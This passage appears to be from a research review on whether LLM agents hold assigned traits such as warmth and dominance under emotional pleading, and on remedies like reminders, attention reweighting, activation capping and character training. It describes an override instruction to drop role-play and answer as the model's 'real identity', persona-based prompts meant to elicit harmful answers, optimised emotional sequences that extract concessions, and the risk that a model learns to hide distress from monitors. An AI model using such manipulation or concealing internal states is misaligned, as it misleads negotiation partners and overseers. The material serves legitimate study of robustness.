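Vaccaro and Curhan claim that agents can stay dominant when faced with emotional appeals. No study seems to have tested this directly. The closest studies either don't assign agents a dominant personality or don't include emotional appeals.

Complementarity favours the claim, since pleading is submissive and submission invites dominance. Training may work against the claim. In *EmoDistill*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that developers train models to be helpful, polite and accommodating, and that this makes them vulnerable to emotional language in negotiations. On this view, an agent can give in to a plea without having emotions, because it has learned to accommodate people who express them. However, *EmoDistill* mostly tests which emotions an agent should express, so it supports the argument only indirectly.

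A direct test would assign agents high or low dominance and have the partner make the same request with and without an emotional appeal, while the facts stay the same. An agent that agrees when a supplier writes "Please, I'm begging you, give us two more weeks" has yielded to the plea. But if the supplier adds that a flood has closed the factory, even a very dominant agent might reasonably agree.

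Experiments without emotional appeals show that assigned traits can make an agent harder to persuade. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026), GPT-4o agents with low assigned agreeableness moved from their opening offer in 90% of bargaining runs, close to the baseline of 95%, but accepted a deal in only 1%. Other models with the same trait kept to their opening offer more often. DeepSeek V3.1 agents moved from it in 47% of runs, compared with 88% at baseline, and Grok-3 agents in 56%, compared with 94%.

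The GPT-4o agents made concessions in their offers but held out on the final decision. Whether they count as firm depends on which is measured, so a test of how agents respond to pleading should record both. Low agreeableness is closer to coldness than to dominance, so an operator who wants a warm, firm agent can't rely on it.

The closest case of assigned dominance is the adaptive virtual patient in *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines*. However, its software could replace the personality instructions during the conversation, so a loss of dominance may simply result from changed instructions.

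### Sad debtors and emotional buyers

Debt collection is a natural setting for studying the effect of pleading, because debtors often have reason to plead. In *EQ-Negotiator*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2025) had one model play a business that had fallen behind on a loan and another play the creditor. The debtor model was given either one emotion to keep throughout or no instruction about emotion. The study mainly tested a system that chooses the creditor's emotions, but it also included creditors without that system, which show how ordinary agents respond.

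The concession score is the final repayment time divided by the time the creditor first proposed. A creditor that asks for payment in 30 days and settles for 120 scores 4. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Debtor's emotion | GPT-4o mini: agreements | GPT-4o mini: time granted | DeepSeek 7B: agreements | DeepSeek 7B: time granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None instructed | 95% | 3.6 (1.5–5.7) | 75% | 5.5 (0.7–9.5) |
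| Sadness | 80% | 4.1 (1.9–6.2) | 50% | 2.0 (1.3–2.8) |
| Fear | 100% | 2.4 (1.6–4.1) | 70% | 3.7 (1.0–7.9) |
| Anger | 100% | 5.5 (2.5–8.4) | 75% | 3.1 (2.0–3.5) |
| Disgust | 85% | 3.5 (2.0–6.5) | 40% | 8.2 (1.2–10.8) |

Sad debtors did not clearly get more time. GPT-4o mini granted them slightly more than debtors with no instructed emotion, and DeepSeek granted them much less. Both granted frightened debtors less time. The intervals are so wide that sadness could have led GPT-4o mini to grant far more time or no extra time.

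The number of negotiations behind each figure is also unclear. The study describes 50 scenarios, but the agreement rates can't be simple counts out of 50, because 75% of 50 is 37.5. They would fit counts out of 20. A sad debtor may also ask for less or give up sooner, so a short repayment time would be weak evidence of the creditor's firmness. The creditors were not assigned dominance, so the results don't test whether they would keep that trait under emotional pressure.

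The pattern is clearer in price haggling. In *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025), buyers that kept one emotion throughout bargained over 20 second-hand items and other goods with sellers that had no emotional instructions. DeepSeek V3.1 sellers conceded more to sad and frightened buyers. GPT-5 mini sellers resisted sadness and fear but conceded to anger and disgust. Gemini 2.5 Pro sellers hardly responded to any of these emotions.

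A model can resist a pleading partner and still give in to an angry one, so a test with one kind of pressure may not predict how the model responds to another. If these differences persist when the seller is told to be dominant, the choice of model will matter as much as the wording of the instruction.

All three models, even Gemini, gave better prices to buyers that followed optimised sequences of emotions. The researchers found these sequences with an evolutionary search for the largest savings in the fewest rounds. This is close to a worst case, because the search optimised each buyer against the same opponents it then faced in the evaluation. The search also adjusted how random the buyer's wording was, so emotion may not explain the whole gain. The result still suggests that a partner can succeed by changing tone when pleading alone would fail.

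Agents can respond to emotional messages very differently, as two examples show. In Liu, Long and Brintrup (2025), an earlier paper also named *EQ-Negotiator*, a GPT-4o debt agent tended to mirror its client's emotions as the client went from sadness to anger to joy. The agent's prompt described the client's emotional state, which may have encouraged this. In an example from *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), a seller begs the buyer to make a deal. In its written reasoning, the buyer calls the plea a likely tactic and recommends a low counteroffer. Recognising a plea as a tactic would help an agent stay firm, but an agent meant to be warm would soon stop seeming so if it treated every plea this way.

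### Ten rounds of personal rebuttals

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether an agent can hold a position against someone who takes the matter personally. Kelley and Riedl had one copy of Qwen3 235B defend a position on a controversial question, such as whether biofuel is sustainable, while another copy disagreed for ten rounds. A judge model compared each of the defender's replies with its opening argument and recorded whether the defender had switched sides.

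There were three versions of the challenger:

- The generic challenger gave ordinary counterarguments.
- With the profile challenger, the defender also received a short description of the challenger's background and personality.
- The personal challenger drew on its own invented experiences, family and feelings, and explained why the question mattered so much to it.

The odds that a defender had switched rose by a factor of about 1.65 per round (a coefficient of 0.50 on a logarithmic scale). The profile alone did not significantly change the odds, but personal rebuttals raised them by a factor of about 2.4 (a coefficient of 0.87). For example, a 10% chance of having switched with a generic challenger would rise to about 21% with personal rebuttals. This example is a rough guide, because the statistical model also let the effect of the rebuttals vary by round.

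The defender yielded when the rebuttals themselves became personal, but knowing a good deal about its challenger from the profile did not make it yield more often.

A second task comes closer to testing whether an agent follows an instruction. The agent was meant to help a user reach a long-term goal, while the user kept insisting on an easier option that would undermine it. The agent again gave in more often as the rounds went on, and the profile made no difference. Personal rebuttals raised the odds of giving in by a factor of about 4.6. The assigned aim was therefore not enough to stop the agent from giving in, although the prompt also listed reasons to please the user and asked for a balanced reply.

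These results count against a general claim that agents are immune to emotional appeals. They don't show that an agent with assigned dominance would have yielded, because Kelley and Riedl assigned the defender no personality. In the debates, its prompt explicitly allowed it to reconsider if the arguments were compelling, so it could switch sides without disobeying instructions. The personal rebuttals also combined emotion with evidence, as a farmer's account of a failed biofuel crop would, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. All the results come from one model arguing with a copy of itself.

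*Advancing AI Negotiations* may already contain data for a better test. An early version of the study reports 1,550 negotiations between 259 people and agents whose prompts varied in dominance. Some of those people probably pleaded, so researchers could find the pleas and compare how much the more and less dominant agents conceded in their next message.

Kelley and Riedl's study is relevant to agents that should be both warm and firm because it measured tone and substance separately. They gave nine models single questions with and without a user profile, and had a judge compare the two replies. On requests for personal advice, the profile made the models warmer but also readier to disagree. The judge found the reply written with the profile more emotionally validating in 65.8% of comparisons and more accepting of the user's view of the problem in 26.8%, where 50% would mean no difference.

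In debates, by contrast, when the user disagreed, the reply written with the profile was more open and less confident in 72.6% of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl attribute the contrast to the model's role, arguing that an adviser uses personal details to give franker advice while a peer uses them to find common ground. The purchasing agent is arguing with the supplier over a date, not advising it, so the debates are probably the closer match.

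## Methods for holding a trait steady, and their costs

An operator who wants the purchasing agent to stay warm and firm can change the agent's instructions, the form of its replies, the calculations the model makes while writing, or the model's training. Anyone who builds an agent can change the first two, but changing the others usually requires access to the model itself.

In the rough formula for attenuation, T = D + λ(A − D), most remedies are meant to keep λ close to 1, so that the instruction keeps its full effect. Training can instead move the default, D, towards the trait the operator wants. With a default warmth of 60, an assigned warmth of 80 and λ at 0.76, the agent's warmth is about 75. If training raises the default to 75, the same λ gives a warmth of about 79.

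### Repeating the instruction

The simplest remedy is to repeat the instruction. Ding and colleagues tried several kinds of reminder with Claude Sonnet 5 in ten of their donated sessions. They assigned no trait because they wanted to restore the default assistant manner. The sessions were ordinary work rather than disputes.

Their own reminder, which they call an anchor, is a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens that the application inserts once. One message is a reminder that the model is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences. Another is a request for one-line commands, followed by an example. In another condition, the researchers inserted the same instructions without the example, once before the session and again just before the test question. They also tried placebos with the same structure as the anchor but unrelated content, such as converting kilometres to metres.

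| What the application inserted | Average score for assistant manner (0–3) |
|---|---|
| The instructions, twice | 2.99 |
| The anchor, once | 2.91 |
| Placebo about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Placebo about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo about headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Nothing | 1.54 |

Repeating the instructions brought the model almost to the top of the scale. The placebos produced 25 to 43% of that improvement, so a short, orderly exchange accounts for part of the effect whatever its content.

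The test also favours the reminder, which tells the model that it has no aesthetic preferences. One of the test questions then asks what kind of code it finds most beautiful. A high score shows that the model follows a recent instruction, but not that its whole manner has recovered.

The anchor still worked about a hundred messages later, but the effect of restating the session's original goal faded. Reminding the purchasing agent to settle the delivery date would therefore probably do little for its warmth. On four Claude models, the anchor scored 0.15 to 0.43 points higher as a recent exchange than the same identity reminder did in the system prompt. Ding and colleagues suggest that recent exchanges carry more weight than a system prompt far back in the input.

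Reminders can interfere with other instructions. In a related test, the models had to output a single command with no introduction or formatting. After the reminder of identity alone, they complied about 30% of the time and wrote replies more than 20 times as long as in the control condition, apparently because the reminder prompted explanations. Adding the example raised compliance to at least 93%. An operator who keeps inserting "be warm" should check that the agent still follows other instructions, such as its refund rules.

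Reminders worked less well for the persona that Leins and colleagues tested, a student with ADHD symptoms. The two studies measured different things, but it may also matter whether a reminder works with the model's training or against it. The reminder in the coding sessions reinforced a manner that training already favours, while playing the student requires forgetfulness and disorder, which training discourages. By the same reasoning, reminding the purchasing agent to be warm should work better than reminding it to be firm.

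### Stronger roles and structured replies

Shekkizhar and colleagues tried three strengths of role prompt to stop customer agents from talking like sellers. In the hotel scenario, the weakest prompt identified the agent only as a customer agent. The next added that the agent needed a room and was looking for the best value. The strongest added that the agent represented only the customer and was "not responsible for the hotel's business success". Gemini 2.5 Flash kept echoing the seller in most conversations with all three prompts, and the OpenAI models responded inconsistently.

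The researchers also tried refreshing the role every few turns by adding a reminder to the agent's own last message in the conversation history, but the agents began to copy the reminder into their replies. One customer agent told the hotel that it had saved the booking details, then printed a heading about reasserting its identity, followed by "You are a customer agent." A model tends to continue the pattern of its earlier messages, so an application should keep reminders out of them.

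A fixed reply format worked better. In each reply, the model filled in two fields, first a short description of the agent's role and then the message, and the application passed only the message to the partner. The text just before each message was therefore a fresh statement of the role rather than the partner's words.

With this format, echoing fell to 9%. That figure covers only GPT models and Claude Sonnet 4, because the Gemini models had trouble combining the format with tools. The 9% therefore excludes the model that echoed most, so comparing it with the rates of up to 70% across all models would be misleading.

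An operator could adapt the format to traits by having the purchasing agent write "warm, and firm on the delivery date" before each message. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested the format only for roles, and none of the partners was hostile or distressed. The trait field could also become a self-report, so judges should see only the message, without the trait field.

### Raising attention to the system prompt

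If assigned traits fade because the model pays less attention to the system prompt, a developer can force it to pay more. Li and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2024, called split-softmax. Let π be the share of attention that goes to the system prompt. The method replaces it with

π′ = π^k

where k is between 0 and 1, and a smaller k means a stronger intervention. It multiplies the weight on every token of the system prompt by π^k / π, and the weight on every other token by (1 − π^k) / (1 − π), so that the weights still add up to 1.

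Suppose the system prompt gets 4% of the attention and k is 0.5. Its share rises to the square root of 0.04, or 20%. Each of its tokens then gets five times as much attention as before, and every other token gets about a sixth less. Increasing attention to an instruction such as "hold firm on price" therefore reduces the agent's attention to the supplier's latest message.

Li and colleagues compared this method with two alternatives. One repeats the system prompt before some or all of the user's messages, where the user can't see it. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. To measure how the methods affected performance, they put questions from a standard general-knowledge test into the middle of the conversations. All three lowered the test score, and stronger settings lowered it more.

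Overall, split-softmax kept the agent to its instructions at least as well as the other methods did for the same loss in exam score. But when the researchers set all three methods to lower the score by the same small amount, split-softmax did better early in the conversation and repetition did better later. Guidance helped a great deal in the first round and much less afterwards. An operator concerned about how the agent behaves at turn 40 therefore has little reason to prefer split-softmax to repetition, which takes up space in the input but requires no access to the model's internals.

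The comparison is now of historical interest. It used one model, LLaMA2-70B-chat, with five system prompts. The conversation partner was another copy of the model with a separate instruction, not a hostile or distressed person.

### A floor under the default character

Activation capping, from *The Assistant Axis*, acts on the model's activations while it writes. It sets a minimum for the projection on the axis that runs from role-play to the default character. At each token, the software replaces the activations h with

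h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

where v is the direction of the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum. If the projection h · v is above τ, the second term is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of v to bring it up to τ.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the axis ran along the first number and the default character had a projection of 5. If τ is 4, a reply at (2, 9) has a projection of 2, so min(2 − 4, 0) is −2 and the reply moves to (4, 9). A reply at (5, 9) stays where it is. The second number, warmth, doesn't change in either case.

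Lu and colleagues set τ so that a quarter of the replies in their collection of role-played and default answers fell below it. This value is close to the model's average projection in its default character. They applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers (the successive stages of its calculation) and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers by assigning the model a persona, the cap reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. Scores for following instructions, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. The researchers chose this setting because it performed best of many on these same tests, so the results would probably be somewhat worse on new ones.

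This is one of the few methods researchers have tried with distressed partners. Lu and colleagues replayed two of the conversations with isolated, attached users with the cap on. Qwen still offered comfort but encouraged its user to turn to other people, and Llama treated the other user's suicidal statements as signs of serious distress. Because the users' messages were unchanged, the replays can't show how a person would have reacted to the better replies, and two conversations are too few to do more than illustrate the effect.

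The cap holds the default character, which may be the opposite of what an operator wants. In the models studied, the traits closest to the default include calm, patient and supportive, and the most distant include sarcastic, flippant and petty. The cap would probably change a warm, calm agent very little. An agent that plays a sarcastic customer to train a company's complaints staff might sit at (1, 2) in the example, and the cap would move it to (4, 2), most of the way to the default. Similarly, when Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, the capped model accepted the role but refused the user's requests or suggested ethical alternatives.

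The same formula could keep warmth above a floor if v pointed from cold replies to warm ones, but Lu and colleagues did not try this. A related method, activation steering, adds a trait's direction to the activations whether or not the trait has weakened, and can overshoot. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) steered a small Llama model towards sarcasm, and one reply about vaccines broke down into exaggerated mock praise and a long, incoherent chain of hyphenated words. A floor might avoid this because it acts only when the trait falls too low.

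### Retraining Gemma to stay calm

Telling Gemma that it was calm still left one in ten of its replies highly distressed, so Soligo and colleagues trained it with direct preference optimisation. This method takes pairs of replies and makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely and the other less likely.

The calming prompts had produced some fully calm conversations. The researchers removed the calming text from these and paired them with distressed replies to the same kind of puzzle. Training on these pairs taught Gemma to give the calm reply without the calming text. After one pass through 280 pairs, the average share of highly distressed replies across all the tests fell from 35% to 0.3%.

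The training pairs contained only number puzzles, but the improvement carried over to ordinary questions and to eight-turn conversations. It also held when the user was disappointed, sarcastic or aggressive, with rejections such as "WRONG! This is pathetic." Those conversations did test a hostile partner, but they lasted only three turns, and the abuse was mild compared with the scripts Guey and colleagues used. When another model used open-ended conversation to provoke negative emotions, the retrained Gemma scored about as low as Llama and Qwen models of similar or larger size.

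Training Gemma to imitate 650 calm replies failed, even on number puzzles. Imitation gives the model examples to follow but none to avoid, which may explain the difference between the two methods, though they also used different training settings and amounts of data.

Retraining prevented lapses better than it repaired them. When Soligo and colleagues had the retrained model continue replies that were already extremely distressed, 38% of the continuations still scored high for distress. An operator should therefore try to keep any remaining lapses out of the model's later input, for example by having the application check each reply and regenerate distressed ones before the customer sees them. The researchers did not test this precaution, but it follows from how much Gemma's own earlier replies contributed to its distress.

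The retrained model scored no lower on tests of mathematics, science, reasoning and emotional understanding. A less visible risk is that training might remove the expression of distress without removing its cause. A model could stop writing that it is frustrated while whatever produced those words still affects its behaviour, perhaps by reducing its effort on the task. People monitoring its text for early signs of trouble would then have one less sign to go on.

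Two checks suggest that this did not happen in Gemma. Retraining only layers 30 to 35 reduced distress almost as well as retraining all the layers, but retraining only the layers from the 40th onwards was not effective. The training therefore seems to change something earlier than the last stages, where the output words are determined. The researchers also found fewer signs of negative emotion in the retrained model's middle layers, even when it was processing highly frustrated text. But they warn that a more capable model might learn to hide such states, and would prefer that developers prevent the instability during the main training rather than patch it afterwards.

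The retraining changed Gemma's default character, and the researchers didn't combine it with an assigned trait. A company that uses Gemma to simulate anxious patients would want to know whether the retrained version can still play one.

### Training a character into the model

Maiya and colleagues trained whole characters into three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The 11 characters included a sarcastic, a remorseful and a loving one. For each, the training had three steps:

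1. The researchers wrote about ten statements in the first person, such as that the assistant enjoys gentle teasing.
2. A larger model answered a set of prompts with these statements in its instructions, and the small model answered the same prompts without them. Preference training then made the small model's replies more like those of the larger one.
3. The small model wrote about its own character and held conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it further on 12,000 of these texts.

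They then tried to make the models break character by adding an instruction to the user's message, such as one to ignore any role-play and answer as the model's "real identity". A classifier predicted the character from each reply. Models given a character through a system prompt broke character most easily, often reverting to the usual helpful assistant. Models trained to have a character kept it best on average.

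This shows that a trained trait is more deeply rooted than an assigned one, but an instruction to be itself is an unusual kind of pressure to put on a model. If training has made the model sarcastic, a sarcastic reply arguably obeys the instruction. If the sarcasm comes from a system prompt, the instruction tells the model to return to its ordinary default. An angry supplier doesn't mention role-play, and none of the tests included a hostile or distressed user.

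A second test is closer to the purchasing agent's problem. The original, untrained model wrote a first reply in its usual manner, and the trained model then had to answer the request "Tell me more." This tested whether the trained model would continue in the manner of the first reply or return to its character. The table shows how well the classifier could identify the character, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

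| Model | After steps 1 and 2 | After all three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The fully trained models mostly returned to character, as a warm agent would need to do after sending one curt message. But returning to character is presumably easier after a bland reply than after an angry one, and the test covered only one further reply.

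Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of general ability, except for a character they had designed to mislead users. The loving character, however, lowered Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, from 54.7 to 47.4. It raised Gemma's score from 43.9 to 46.6 and left Llama's almost unchanged. The effect of warmth on accuracy seems to vary by model, so an operator has to measure it for each one.

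A model judge also rated replies from the trained models as more coherent than those from the prompted models in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, may have favoured the trained models because they had learned to write replies like its own.

Trained characters are also less flexible than prompted ones. Vaccaro and Curhan want to vary warmth and dominance freely across thousands of negotiations. With a system prompt, they only have to change a number, but this kind of training would require a separate version of the model for every combination of warmth and dominance levels.

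Neither of these training methods directly rewards a model for staying in character through a long conversation. Reinforcement learning can, by scoring a model's behaviour over many turns and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded models for agreeing with their persona description and with their own earlier statements. They trained models to simulate patients, students and chat partners, and reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. Any distress in these conversations comes mainly from the person the trained model is playing, so the result doesn't show how well an agent would keep its traits when talking to a distressed partner. An agent can also grow colder over forty turns without contradicting itself, so consistency is only part of holding a trait steady.

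### When the agent should change its manner

A method that prevents every change in manner also prevents the useful ones. If the supplier writes that a worker has died in the factory, an agent assigned to be cheerful should stop being cheerful. Unchanged friendliness towards an abusive partner can come across as mockery or as permission to carry on. Soligo and colleagues aimed for almost no negative expression, but they doubt that this is fully desirable when a user is hostile.

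Some of this conflict comes from how operators word a trait. "Be cheerful" prescribes a tone, and no tone suits every message. An agent told to "be considerate" can be brief with a grieving supplier and patient with a confused one. The second wording is harder to test, because a judge has to decide what consideration required at each turn. A judge who looks only for friendly words would record the brief replies as a drop in warmth.

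The conflict is more serious when the trait is firmness. Suppose a debtor tells a collection agent that he can't go on living with the debt. An agent that responds by repeating the repayment date keeps its assigned dominance but fails the debtor. In the two conversations with the activation cap, steadiness protected the user because the cap preserved the default assistant's caution. A cap that preserved assigned dominance could put the user at risk. Whichever method an operator uses to hold a trait steady, the agent needs an exception for emergencies.

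*Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* takes the opposite approach to all these remedies and lets a virtual patient's personality change during the conversation. Software rates the ongoing conversation, and a state machine, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them, selects the personality instructions for the patient's next reply. Through these rules, the designers decide how the partner may influence the agent.

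A shop or a buyer could use a simpler rule. For example, after two hostile messages in a row, the purchasing agent's warmth setting might drop from 80 to 60 while its dominance stays at 80. Two civil messages would return warmth to 80. Because the application writes the current setting into the prompt each time, this rule also has the benefits of a reminder.

Such a rule changes what counts as drift. If judges rate the agent's warmth at 62 during the insults, the agent is close to its target of 60. If they rate it at 61 after the supplier has calmed down, the agent is 19 points below its target of 80, and the operator knows that it has failed to recover. With a fixed target of 80, both ratings would count as about the same amount of drift.

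The rule works only if the software interprets the partner's messages correctly. It could classify a sarcastic "Great, another delay" as civil and restore the agent's warmth at the wrong moment. Partners can also learn to exploit the rule. If pleading lowers the agent's dominance, a supplier who notices this can plead every month. A trait that changes in response to the partner is also unsuitable for Vaccaro and Curhan's experiments, which need to hold one side's personality fixed to measure its effect on the other.
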